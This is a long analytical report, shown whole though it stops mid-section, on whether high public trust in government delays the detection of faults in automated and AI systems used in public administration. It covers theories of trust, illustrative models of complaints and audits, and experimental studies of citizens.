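# High public trust in government and the risks of AI in public administration

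## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Public authorities in most rich countries use automated systems to calculate benefits, select people for fraud checks and answer questions from the public. Some of these systems turn out to be faulty. Does high public trust in government make it less likely that anyone notices the faults, so that they last longer and harm more people?

The complacency hypothesis, as this report uses the term, is that high public trust in government increases the risks of using AI in public administration. It is plausible because people who believe that the authorities get things right have little reason to check them. But countries with high trust in government also tend to have independent courts, audit offices and newspapers, and these may be the reason for the trust. People in a high-trust country could therefore take longer than people elsewhere to notice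 a fault in an AI system, or they could catch it sooner.

### Trust, and deserving it

Institutional trust is a person's belief that public bodies will act as they should. Surveys usually measure it on a scale from 0 to 10. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs one such survey. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) treats answers of 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral and anything below 5 as low or no trust.

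Scholars often use "trust" in a more demanding sense than surveys do. Duenas-Cid and Calzati (2023), in *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies*, reviewed definitions from several disciplines and found two common traits: the person who trusts takes the weaker position voluntarily, and runs a risk by doing so. That fits a patient choosing a surgeon better than a benefit claimant, who can't choose another benefits office. Surveys of trust in government measure a belief about public bodies, which may or may not change what the person does.

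Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust, is whether a public body deserves that belief. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* lists its usual components as competence, benevolence and integrity. An agency can have honest staff who wish claimants well and still run software that miscalculates.

The British Post Office, a state-owned company, shows what trust without trustworthiness can do. It prosecuted hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran its branches after a faulty accounting system had produced false shortfalls, a case that the OECD cites as a warning about unchecked software. Courts convicted on that evidence. They believed the Post Office and its software, and neither deserved it. (The trust that did the damage was the courts' own, which no opinion survey measures.)

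Estonia comes close to the reverse. Over 40% of Estonians in the OECD's survey had low confidence in their government's use of AI, even though it has done more than most governments to earn their confidence. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) lists Estonia among only six member countries that have both a public register of algorithmic tools and a transparency standard, meaning a rule that agencies must document those tools. A register does not prove that the systems on it work.

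Social trust is trust in other people in general, not in public bodies. Surveys typically measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted. Someone can trust their neighbours but not the tax office. However, the Nordic countries score high on both kinds of trust, so a comparison between countries can easily attribute the effects of one to the other.

Scrutiny means any act of checking a public decision or system. Trust is a belief, and a person can combine it with scrutiny. For example, a taxpayer may think the tax office is honest and still redo its arithmetic. The phrase "watchful trust", from Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, suits this combination. The complacency hypothesis therefore needs evidence that trusting people check less, because it does not follow from the meanings of "trust" and "scrutiny".

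### Rules, scores and generated text

The oldest automated systems in government apply fixed rules. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* describes them as a series of if-then statements. For example, if a claimant's income is above the limit, then the system stops the payment. A person wrote every rule, so another person can read it and find any mistake, if the agency discloses the rule. A mistake in a rule also affects everyone in the same position in the same way.

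Such software affects people the same way whether or not it is called AI, and some people deny that it is AI. One example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out 470,000 incorrect debt notices. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* concedes that "automated decision-making system" describes the scheme better.

A risk-scoring system ranks people by their estimated chance of fraud or error, so that officials know whom to investigate. Many such systems use machine learning, in which software derives patterns from past cases instead of following rules written by people, and their mistakes are harder to see. Suppose that 2,000 of an agency's 100,000 claimants owe money back, and that its system flags 5,000 people, including 1,000 of those 2,000. Picking 5,000 people at random would have found about 100, so the system is ten times better than chance, but four in five of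 the people it flags owe nothing. This could be a tolerable nuisance or a disaster, depending on what happens to them next. To find out whether the errors fall mainly on a particular group, such as immigrants, somebody has to compare thousands of files.

Generative AI produces new text. Officials use it to draft letters and summarise documents, and some agencies let it answer the public directly. Its mistakes are fluently written and can differ from one answer to the next, so a checker has no rule or ranked list to examine.

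Any of these techniques can be used to automate decisions or to support them. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes without a person judging the case. In decision support, the system gives a score or recommendation to an official, who formally decides. The academic literature often does not distinguish between the two. Lahusen and colleagues, for example, use "algorithmic decision-making" for both software that aids decisions and software that makes them.

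The difference is real, but an official who formally makes the decision may do little more than confirm the system's red flag when there are forty files to get through. Automation bias means following a system's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence. Selective adherence, a related tendency, means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

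US federal agencies must report on testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses of AI, and a use is high-impact only if the AI is the "principal basis" for an outcome. An agency can therefore avoid the stricter checks by saying that an official signs off on the outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier category between 2024 and 2025. In more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who helped to write the previous administration's policy, objects in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it is very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis when a system informs a human, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the process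 at all.

### Where governments use them

In 2025 the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reviewed 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government. Of these, 45 were in the design and delivery of public services. Uses in civic participation and justice were also common, while those in policy evaluation were rare. About six in ten uses were meant to automate, streamline or tailor processes, nearly half to improve decisions or forecasts, and a quarter to detect improper transactions or integrity risks. Only 4% offered something that people outside government could use for their own purposes. Tax and procurement offices relied heavily on fixed rules, while police and anti-corruption bodies relied more on machine learning. Few offices of any kind relied on generative AI.

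The OECD's analysts thought all 200 could pose some risk. They saw potential for operational failure in 93%, ethical harm such as bias in 56%, public resistance in 50%, and the exclusion of people without digital skills or access in 38%. These figures do not measure how often such problems occurred.

The OECD collected its cases from desk research, officials and its own databases, and warns that they do not represent government AI as a whole. Some officials suggested that older, simpler systems have become so ordinary that nobody reports them any more. The sample may therefore miss systems like Robodebt, which was old and simple.

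Newer figures show wider use. In the OECD's 2026 results, 35 of the 36 member countries that took part use AI somewhere in government. The share using it in internal processes rose from 70% in 2023 to 86% in 2025, and in public services from 67% to 75%. Governments in 64% of the countries use generative AI, most often to help officials draft, search and summarise. Germany and the United States did not take part, and the answers only cover the period up to the end of 2024, which is old for data on AI.

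In the separate inventory for the United States, Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 federal agencies in 2025, five times the number in 2023. Of these, 445 were high-impact. Part of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425 in a year, but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. The inventories also miss tools that agencies don't know their staff are using, and nobody can audit those. Drawing on 31 interviews in eight public administrations, the European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) reported that civil servants often try out commercial tools outside official channels.

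### Who can check

Quite a few people are in a position to catch a fault, and they see different parts of it.

- The person affected knows the facts of the case better than anyone, but sees only that one case and may have no idea that a computer was involved.
- The caseworker sees many cases and can notice a pattern, if the job leaves time for it and the managers want to hear.
- The agency's own lawyers can ask whether the system has a basis in law, and its internal auditors whether the results are right. Both work for the organisation that chose the system.
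- Oversight bodies are institutions whose job is to check the administration: courts, audit offices, data protection authorities, and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies. Many can demand documents. A court, though, has to wait for somebody to sue.
- Parliament can question ministers, hold inquiries and change the law.
- The press can put scattered complaints together and make them embarrassing.

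Checks designed specifically for AI are still limited. Of the 36 countries in the OECD's 2026 results, 30 have an oversight or advisory body for AI, but these bodies mostly write guidance, and fewer of them audit or enforce. Fourteen countries require a risk assessment before an agency uses an AI system, eleven audit systems afterwards, and eight have a feedback or complaint mechanism for citizens. Agencies don't always carry out the checks they are required to. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use at US agencies lack some of the required risk information. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2024 that the Dutch central government often does not assess the risks of its AI. Citizens wronged by a decision made with software can still turn to ordinary appeals, courts and ombudsmen, so a lot depends on whether they do.

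### Four links and a rival

The complacency hypothesis bundles together four claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. Citizens who trust the government more check its decisions less.
2. Where trust in government is high, officials check their systems less.
3. Where trust in government is high, oversight bodies check the administration less.
4. When people check less, faults last longer and so do more harm.

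Detection time is the natural measure for the claim about duration. It runs from a faulty system's introduction until the authorities officially accept that it is faulty. The measure is imperfect because a long detection time can mean that nobody looked, which is complacency in the ordinary sense, but it can also mean that people looked and complained without result, which is not.

Invented numbers can show why it matters which links hold. Suppose citizens, officials and oversight bodies each have a 30% chance of exposing a given fault in any year, independently of one another. The fault then has about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of going unexposed in a given year, and it takes 1.5 years on average to be exposed. If trust halves only the citizens' chance, the average rises to 1.7 years. If trust halves all three, it rises to 2.6. Complacency in one group therefore adds fairly little delay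 as long as the other two stay alert.

In practice they are not independent. Courts need claimants, ombudsmen need complaints, and reporters need people who will talk. If citizens stop objecting, these institutions may also become less active, even though nobody inside them trusts the government any more than before. To an outside observer, this would look the same as complacent oversight.

The rival view is that causation runs the other way, from good checks to trust. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* takes this idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that democracies create a culture of trust because they build distrust into their institutions. These checks act as insurance for anyone who takes the risk of trusting. If he is right, high-trust countries should find faults sooner than others. Both views could also be right at different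 stages, if strong checks earn trust and trusting people then stop using them. A correlation between trust and strong oversight in a single year fits either explanation.

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain well. Experiments on citizens help show whether trusting people object less. Experiments on officials help show how closely they examine a system's output, but an official's trust in a score is different from the public's trust in government. Surveys record attitudes, not whether people check. A pattern among individuals also does not necessarily hold across countries. The OECD found, for example, that people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but that high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic than others.

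Researchers can't run experiments on oversight bodies such as supreme courts, so the evidence about them has to come from cases: Robodebt, several systems in the Nordic countries, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Detection times can be worked out from the dates in the same cases. Only a comparison between countries can test the whole hypothesis, but there are few countries to compare, and they differ in many ways besides trust.

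## What theory predicts about trust and checking

Most of the theory behind the complacency hypothesis starts from the fact that nobody has time to check everything. In *Trust and Power*, whose first half dates from 1968, the German sociologist Luhmann (2017) argued that the future always holds more possibilities than anyone can plan for. A person who took them all seriously would never decide anything. By trusting, people "prune the future" to a size they can handle. According to *Why We Need a History of Trust*, in Reviews in History, everyone who gathers information has to stop at some point and act on what they know and how they feel, which partly means acting on trust.

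If that is right, much of the benefit of trust comes from checking less. A taxpayer who trusts the tax office but still redoes all its arithmetic gains little from that trust.

### Trust as a substitute for checking

Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes trust from confidence, which means relying on others without having chosen to. Buying a used car takes trust, and a buyer who ends up with a defective car will regret the choice. Someone out for a Sunday walk has confidence that passing cars will stay on the road, and has never considered an alternative. People with confidence neglect the possibility of disappointment, partly because it is rare and partly because they don't know what else to do. When they are disappointed, they blame someone else.

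Most people who open a letter from a benefits office don't think of checking the decision, so surveys of "trust in government" probably measure a good deal of what Luhmann called confidence, which is relying on something without considering alternatives. This makes complacency more plausible, since these people never weigh up whether to check. But Luhmann also held that confidence can turn into trust once people see that they have a choice. A decision letter that explains plainly how to object might have that effect.

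Warren, in the collection *Democracy and Trust* (1999), applied the point about scarce attention to democracy. Citizens depend on far more decisions than they can follow. When they trust an authority, they give up the chance to influence its decisions because they assume it shares their interests. If it does, they can spend their limited time on matters where they have good reason for distrust, but if it doesn't, their trust can hide the conflict of interest and help sustain an exploitative relationship. The assumption is often unsafe in politics, which consists largely of conflicts of interest, and Warren wants elections, free speech and the separation of powers to limit what a trusted authority can do.

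His argument only works for warranted trust, but people who have stopped paying attention to an agency are badly placed to notice when it no longer deserves their trust.

Trust may also make people accept decisions because of who made them. In *Trust, gullibility and skepticism*, Norris (2022) lists benefits that scholars have claimed for trust, including William Gamson's claim that it legitimates governments. Legitimacy helps a government that has to raise taxes or close schools in a pandemic, but it is less useful to a claimant if it leads her to accept a benefit payment that a computer has miscalculated.

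Russell Hardin, another contributor to Warren's collection, thought that citizens should not trust government. As Warren explains Hardin's reasoning, I can trust you only if I have reason to expect that you will act in my interest because doing so is in yours. I therefore need to know something about your motives. No citizen knows the motives of the thousands of officials who make up a government, so a citizen who trusts it can only do so by "mistaken inference". We may depend on government and find it predictable, but Hardin does not count that as trust.

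Hardin (2011) argued in *Government without Trust* that theories that base trust on a person's character or moral commitment also cannot readily be applied to institutions. They fit software even worse, because software has no motives. In Hardin's view, a fall in trust is no cause for alarm, and very high trust is hard to justify.

Möllering (2013), in *Comment on Hardin, ‘Government without trust’*, granted that trust in government may be overrated, but thought it an overstatement to call such trust impossible or unnecessary. Claus Offe, also in Warren's collection, suggested that people can trust an institution in the sense that they know its basic rules and values, and know that the people inside regard these as binding. A claimant could trust a benefits office in this way without having met anyone who works there, but she would still have no particular reason to trust its software.

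### When a check pays

A simple model makes the prediction about citizens more precise. Suppose that a person receives a decision, and that a check would find and correct any fault in it. Checking is worth the trouble when

believed chance of a fault × loss from the fault > cost of checking.

Suppose an undetected faulty decision costs someone 2,000 euros, and checking a decision costs her 50 euros, including the value of her time. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 50/2,000, or 2.5%. If she believes that 1% of decisions are faulty, she expects to gain only 20 euros from a check, so she doesn't make one. If the true rate is 5%, the check was worth 100 euros on average and she should have made it, although her choice was sensible given what she believed.

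In this model trust matters only near the threshold. A person whose believed chance of a fault falls from 20% to 10% still checks, while one who goes from 3% to 2% stops. The size of the loss matters as well. For a loss of 100 euros the threshold is 50%, so hardly anyone will check, whatever they think of the government. For 20,000 euros it is 0.25%, and even very trusting people will get the papers out. Trust should therefore make the most difference for middling sums. (People also learn from the decision itself. A demand to repay money that you know you never received is good evidence of a fault, while an underpayment can go unnoticed for years.)

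The assumption that a check always puts things right is generous. In practice a person has to object, and somebody has to accept the objection. Trust in that somebody pushes the other way. Here are three people who face the same loss of 2,000 euros and the same cost of 50:

| Person | Believed chance of a fault | Believed chance that an objection to a fault succeeds | Expected gain | Objects? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
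| Trusts the agency and the appeal body | 2% | 90% | 36 euros | No |
| Distrusts the agency, trusts the appeal body | 5% | 90% | 90 euros | Yes |
| Distrusts both | 5% | 40% | 40 euros | No |

People object to a decision when they think badly of the agency that made it and well of the body that hears appeals. People who are content with the agency don't object, and neither do those who have lost faith in both. A survey question about trust in "government" in general can't identify the people who would object. Theory alone also doesn't settle whether higher institutional trust means fewer objections, because that depends on whether trust changes people's view of the agency or of the appeal body more. Answering that requires experiments and surveys.

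### Trust based on evidence

In the first version of the model, the harm arises because the person believes the rate is 1% when it is actually 5%. If the true rate had been 1%, her trust would have saved her an afternoon of needless checking. This is close to the view of the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who thinks public debate focuses far too much on the level of trust and too little on whether people place it well.

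O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* starts from the observation that trust is valuable to those who give it only if the other party deserves it. Polls can't show who does. In 2007, 90% of British respondents told Ipsos MORI that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Those are attitudes to a type of person, which people can hold without any evidence about a particular doctor. Other people's trust isn't evidence either. O'Neill notes that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, despite what advertisers like to suggest.

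To decide whether to trust a public institution, people need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. This evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness and because outsiders can't easily see how public institutions work. So people rely on indirect evidence, including audits. According to O'Neill, an audit gives the institution an incentive to behave well and gives the public grounds for trusting it or refusing to. A system of accountability can do one of these and fail at the other. Her example is the medical consent form, which may protect a hospital from liability without informing the patient. A public register of algorithms could easily fail in the same way if it helps a specialist find a fault but gives a claimant nothing she can use.

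Norris's book *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) also argues that trust can be a mistake. It defines a sceptical judgement as a reasonably accurate prediction of what an agent will do, based on the agent's past performance and the guardrails that deter dishonesty. Cynics underestimate the agent's performance, and credulous people overestimate it. The 1% believer in the model is credulous in this sense, although she may have had no way of knowing better.

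In *Trust in Government Redux*, Norris (2022) tested whether people can judge if their government deserves trust. She compared trust in political institutions, using surveys from about 80 societies between 2017 and 2021, with experts' ratings of how well each country was governed. In societies with free media, people trusted their institutions more where experts rated control of corruption, effectiveness and the rule of law more highly. She found no such relationship in closed societies, and a weaker one in less educated societies.

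A reviewer of *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023) found the analysis convincing but disliked the word "credulous" for people whose rulers control all the news. The reviewer also pointed out that dividing countries into two groups puts Denmark with Bolivia and Croatia with China.

Norris's findings are also hard to apply to government AI, because she classifies whole societies and a secret risk-scoring system is a closed area inside an open one. Danes may be very good judges of how corrupt their politicians are and still have no information about the variables in a fraud model. By her own reasoning, people will be bad at judging a system they lack information about. Her results give some reason to think that high trust in open countries is broadly deserved, but they don't show that any particular piece of software deserves it.

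### Good institutions first, trust second

The Swedish political scientist Bo Rothstein argues that trust results mainly from how institutions behave. In Norris's summary of his argument, trust in government is widespread in the Nordic region because its societies are safe and have universal public services and benefits, open and well-functioning democracy, very little corruption, and professional standards in the administration. Universal services bring nearly everyone into contact with the state, so if officials treat people competently and impartially, most of the population learns this first-hand and comes to trust the government.

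If trust mainly reflects how reliable a government is, a person who believes that 1% of decisions are faulty is likely to live in a country where about 1% are. High trust is then a sign of low risk, and a government that loses trust has probably given its citizens reason to distrust it.

The evidence for this order of events is suggestive. Norris cites several studies that link corruption to lower trust, but they describe the relationship as reciprocal. In her own data, people who see little corruption trust the government more, which would fit either order. O'Neill noticed that polls generally reported falling trust over twenty or thirty years of ever stricter accountability, which fits the theory badly, and she was astonished that so few people had investigated why. The fall itself is open to doubt, since Norris's *In Praise of Skepticism* reports no general downward trend in political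 trust. Even if trust did fall in Britain, the new controls may have been bad ones, as O'Neill thought some of them were.

A bigger weakness here is that the institutions in Rothstein's account earned trust through low corruption and professional officials, which protect people against bribery and favouritism. A program can be free of both faults and still miscalculate someone's weekly income by dividing the annual figure by the wrong number of weeks.

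### From one objection to the general fault

So far this section has considered whether one person objects to one decision. The harm from a faulty system also depends on how long it takes someone to realise that the fault affects many cases. A second model, which is only an illustration with invented numbers, links individual objections to that delay.

If the person affected challenges each wrong decision with probability *p*, and each challenge exposes the general fault with probability *q*, then each wrong decision has a probability *pq* of leading to exposure. The expected number of wrong decisions, up to and including the one that leads to exposure, is 1/(*pq*). Let *q* be 0.01, so that one challenge in a hundred exposes the fault.

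- If people challenge 2% of wrong decisions, the system makes 5,000 of them on average before exposure. At 500 a month, that takes 10 months.
- If they challenge 1%, it makes 10,000, which takes 20 months.
- If they challenge 1% and the system makes only 250 wrong decisions a month, exposure takes 40 months and the total is still 10,000.

In this model, halving the error rate does not change the expected total number of victims. People discover the fault only through its victims, so fewer victims a month means slower discovery. A fault that lasted 40 months may therefore have hurt no more people than one that lasted 20, so detection time alone can be a misleading measure of harm.

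The number of wrong decisions made before exposure also depends heavily on luck. When the expected number is 10,000, there is an even chance of exposure before about 7,000 and a one in ten chance that the number passes 23,000. Two countries with the same level of scrutiny could easily have detection times that differ by a factor of three.

The model leaves out at least three things, and they don't all point the same way.

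Routine audits don't depend on complaints. Suppose auditors have a 5% chance of finding the fault in any month. With 500 wrong decisions a month, the expected total is about 3,300 if people challenge 2% of them and 5,000 if they challenge 1%. Complacency still adds to the harm, but by about 1,700 wrong decisions rather than the 5,000 it would add without audits. With audits, a lower error rate also reduces the harm, because auditors keep checking at the same pace while fewer people are hurt.

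Unpublished rulings make the problem worse, because an agency that loses an appeal can correct the one file and otherwise continue as before. If nobody outside the case hears about the ruling, *q* may be close to zero, and then even many objections achieve little.

Trust can matter much more than the formula suggests when complaints are considered together. A single complaint rarely proves anything, but ten similar ones in the same month might persuade a newspaper to investigate. If people challenge 2% of 500 wrong decisions a month, there are ten complaints a month on average, and the chance of at least ten in a given month is a little over one half. If greater trust halves the challenge rate to 1%, the average falls to five and the chance of ten or more falls to about 3%. The typical wait for a month with at least ten complaints then rises from about two months to more than two and a half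 years.

### What automation changes

None of this theory is specific to computers, and people trusted benefits offices long before they had any. Automation matters for two reasons.

First, trust carries over from the old system to the new one. People who use a new digital service usually already know the organisation behind it. Duenas-Cid and Calzati found in the research on public administration that trust in such services depends partly on how the public already sees the institution. Suppose human caseworkers got 1% of decisions wrong for thirty years, and the agency then installs software that gets 5% wrong. A claimant who still expects a 1% error rate is drawing a reasonable conclusion from thirty years of experience, but that experience was with a different system.

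She may also be slow to correct herself. According to a study that Duenas-Cid and Calzati cite, trust depends less on proof of trustworthiness than on a lack of evidence against it, while a few well-aimed pieces of information can be enough to create distrust. So a fault that nobody talks about leaves trust intact, but *p* could rise very fast after the first big newspaper story.

The second reason is scale. An official who misreads a rule and gets five decisions a month wrong will make 1,800 wrong decisions in thirty years. With *p* and *q* both at 1%, that official will most likely retire before anyone notices. Software with the same error can make that many wrong decisions in less than four months at the rate used above. However, identical mistakes are easier to link than the varied mistakes of a hundred officials, and correcting one line of code can stop them all.

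High-trust countries may also have more digital systems that can go wrong. In *Social trust and public digitalization*, van Kersbergen and Tinggaard Svendsen (2024) argue that high social trust makes it easier to digitalise the public sector, which benefits society as a whole. In their simple game-theoretic model, a high-trust culture has a positive externality, meaning it benefits people who did nothing to produce it. They also report that countries with more social trust have more digital public sectors. This is an association, and it concerns trust in other people, so it is not direct evidence about trust in government.

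The number of automated systems a country runs matters for any comparison of harm between countries. If a trusting country runs twice as many systems as a suspicious one, and each system is equally likely to be faulty, the trusting country will have twice as many faults. A count of scandals would then make it look complacent, even if its citizens and auditors are just as alert.

Van Kersbergen and Tinggaard Svendsen have the opposite worry to the one behind the complacency hypothesis. They accept that high-trust countries need the rule of law and some control mechanisms, but warn that too much control could crowd out trust and undermine arrangements that benefit both citizens and government. They describe this as a possible future challenge that follows from their argument. It is hard to weigh against the harm from undetected faults without knowing how much control is too much. The audits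 in the illustration above would hardly count as too much, since most claimants would never notice them.

### Trust in the other direction

Officials decide whether to trust citizens, just as citizens decide whether to trust the state. In *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Parviainen, Koski and colleagues (2025) use "institutional trust" for this two-way relationship, a broader meaning than the term has in surveys. Their model has four parts: policymakers' trust in automated systems and in citizens, and citizens' trust in automated systems and in policymakers.

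These forms of trust can vary independently, and some combinations look more dangerous than others. If most citizens trust the government, and the government trusts its software but suspects a certain group of claimants of fraud, it will build systems to catch them and tend to believe the results. The majority will see little reason to object on the group's behalf. Such suspicion also lowers *q*, because officials who expect people to cheat will discount their complaints. An official Swedish report, cited in one of the studies that Parviainen and colleagues reviewed, criticized the existing controls for assuming that most people cheat.

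The model also allows for less rational trust. Psychological research cited by Parviainen and colleagues suggests that people who face procedures they can't understand feel insecure, and make up for their lack of knowledge and power by trusting the authorities without good reason. If so, a system's opacity could be one reason people scrutinize it less. Policymakers who buy software they don't understand may react the same way.

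The evidence for this is thin. Parviainen and colleagues applied their model to ten studies published between 2017 and 2022. Only two explicitly examined policymakers' trust in automation, and only one looked at distrust of citizens as a motive for automation. None measured how much vulnerable groups trust automated decisions, although these groups depend most on the agencies that use them.

This last gap matters because national averages describe such groups badly. People who are financially insecure, have little education or face discrimination report lower trust in government than others do. If only belief mattered, they would check more. But checking is also harder for them if they have no computer or struggle with official language. For someone who would have to give up the equivalent of 200 euros to contest a loss of 2,000, the threshold is 10%. She could believe that 8% of decisions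 are wrong, far more than her neighbours do, and still not object.

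## Experiments on citizens

The most direct test of whether trust makes people check less would be to raise trust in government among randomly chosen people and then count how many of them look into a decision. Researchers have mostly tested parts of this. Some have raised trust and asked about political views, and others have described government AI to people and asked how they felt about it. The studies closest to the complacency hypothesis are about fusion power, oil and the recession that began in 2008, rather than AI.

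### Complexity and not wanting to know

Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, predicted that people who feel they do not understand an important public issue will avoid learning about it. In their account, feeling ignorant makes people feel dependent on the government. Because it is unpleasant to doubt something you depend on, they trust the government more, and then they avoid information that could undermine that trust. This keeps them ignorant, so the process can repeat.

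Shepherd and Kay tested this in five studies. The table gives the effects of complexity as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Study | Participants | Topic | Effect on trust | Effect on avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 Canadian students | Fusion power | 0.61 | – |
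| 2 | 46 Canadian students | Biofuel | 0.61 | – |
| 3 | 163 Americans | Oil shortage | – | 0.62 if the shortage was near, 0.17 if it was distant |
| 4 | 197 Americans | The economy | – | About 0.35 for negative and vague news, among those the recession affected most |
| 5 | 58 Canadians | The economy | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In Study 1, half the students read a plain description of two experimental kinds of fusion power, and the other half read one full of jargon. On a 9-point scale, trust in Canada's energy agencies to manage the technology averaged 5.4 in the plain-description group and 6.3 in the jargon group. This is odd, since a technology that is harder to understand is presumably also harder to manage.

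Study 2 did the same with a biofuel and added a measure of dependence. The students rated how well pictures of figures labelled "public" and "government" represented the relationship between the two. Those who had read the jargon rated the pictures of dependence as more fitting (5.1 against 4.3), and these ratings statistically explained part of their higher trust. They were also more willing to let politicians rather than scientists have the final say on energy.

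Study 3 measured avoidance. Participants rated how far the management of energy resources was over their heads, then read that the United States had either 40 or 240 years of recoverable oil left. They then rated statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is". People who found the subject complex agreed more, but only if they had read the 40-year version. Because participants rated the complexity themselves, its link to avoidance is a correlation.

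Study 4 used a measure closer to behaviour. Participants read about the economy in either a simple blog post or a chapter from an economics book that presented it as a complex system. They then rated how much they wanted to read nine articles, judging by the titles, and believed they might be given one of their favourites. Among those who read the blog post, people who felt more affected by the recession were keener to read bad news about the economy. This relationship disappeared among those who read the book chapter. So when a subject looks too hard, people with more to lose may not check more, contrary to what the earlier cost-benefit model assumes.

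Shepherd and Kay think that these readers were protecting their faith in the government. In a pretest, 62 other people had rated the negative titles as the most likely to challenge the idea that the government can manage the economy, and complexity did not reduce interest in the positive ones. But people might also avoid bad news because it is depressing, and Study 4 did not measure trust. Among those least affected by the recession, the book chapter increased interest in the negative articles.

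Only Study 5 measured trust and avoidance in the same people. Both were higher after the complex text. A statistical model in which dependence leads to trust and trust leads to avoidance fitted the answers better than two models with a different order. However, Shepherd and Kay varied only the complexity of the text, not trust, so complexity could have raised trust and avoidance separately. Avoidance was also mild, averaging 3.1 on a 7-point scale after the complex text and 2.4 after the simple one. Even people who read the complex text tended to disagree that they would rather not know.

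The small samples are a bigger problem. In Study 1, the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to one twice as large as reported. If the true effect were 0.61, a study with 48 people would fail to detect it almost half the time. Several of the main results only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Two later studies match the complacency hypothesis most closely because they treat confidence in government as the cause. In *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters*, Shepherd and Kay (2014) looked at the economic crisis and BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. When people saw the government as competent and able to act, they were less inclined to learn about the disaster or get involved. But an ordinary person loses little by leaving an oil spill to the government, since she couldn't have capped the well anyway,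 whereas a claimant who leaves her own payment to the government may lose money.

### Attempts to replicate

Direct replications of the 2012 studies are hard to find, but researchers have retested two related claims, and both failed.

Shepherd and Kay built on compensatory control theory, which holds that people who feel they lack control look for it in something outside themselves, such as a government or a god. In the classic experiment, people reminded of their lack of control believed more strongly in a controlling God, but each group had only nine participants. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019). They found moderate to strong evidence that the effect does not exist. This doesn't refute the whole theory, because the replication concerned God and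 not the government, and an earlier analysis of 55 experiments had found effects on a wide range of other beliefs. A modest effect remained after a later correction for unpublished results.

The second claim is that people defend their country's system through what they buy. A 2019 replication with 497 people found no sign of the predicted pattern in their choice between national and international T-shirts, according to FORRT's *When Your World Must Be Defended*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications. Kay co-authored this original study too.

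These failures are a reason to treat the 2012 results as a hypothesis worth testing with a few thousand people rather than an established fact about citizens.

### Raising trust at random

Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, varied trust itself in three experiments. Political scientists had long believed that distrust of the government keeps Americans from supporting more redistribution, mostly because surveys found more support among people who trusted the government. Peyton gave randomly chosen participants information about political corruption that greatly increased their trust. The estimated effects on support for redistribution were small, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and similar to those in two placebo experiments.

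The method works because views of politicians' honesty strongly influence trust. Martin, Orr and colleagues, including Peyton, showed this in experiments on Americans in *Political probity increases trust in government* (2020). The method also assumes that news about corruption affects views on redistribution only through trust, which is a weaker assumption than a survey analysis needs.

In *Political trust and redistribution preferences*, Devine (2024) ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people in Britain, including versions in which redistribution would mean higher taxes, where trust ought to matter most. He also followed about 12,600 people in a Swiss survey over 19 years. Neither a randomly induced rise in trust nor a change in a person's own trust over the years had more than a negligible effect on support for redistribution. At any given time, however, people with more trust favoured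 redistribution more. Devine suggests that this correlation comes from stable characteristics that shape both attitudes. He notes that one earlier American experiment found that distrust reduces support for transfers to the poor, but that the effect was small and the treatment mixed several things together.

A finding that trusting people check less can mislead in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 people with secure jobs and 1,000 without. Of the secure, 80% trust the government, compared with 40% of the insecure. In a given year, 2% of the secure and 6% of the insecure object to a decision, whether or not they trust the government. The 1,200 trusting people then file 40 objections, a rate of 3.3%, and the 800 distrusting people also file 40, a rate of 5%. Trust has no effect on objections in this example, so a campaign to make people less trusting would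 not produce any more of them.

Peyton's result doesn't rule out an effect of trust on checking. Views on redistribution are linked to income and ideology, and people may hold them for decades, whereas reading a decision letter carefully is a small choice that a passing feeling of confidence could easily influence. Experimenters would also have to decide which kind of trust to raise, since believing that politicians are more honest need not make people more confident in the benefits office's calculations.

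### Telling people about AI in government

Experiments on government AI usually vary what people know about a system and then measure trust as the outcome. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) recruited a sample of about 1,200 people that resembled the UK population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant read three short scenarios, on tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment for bail. The survey blocked the "continue" button for 30 seconds so that participants would read the text.

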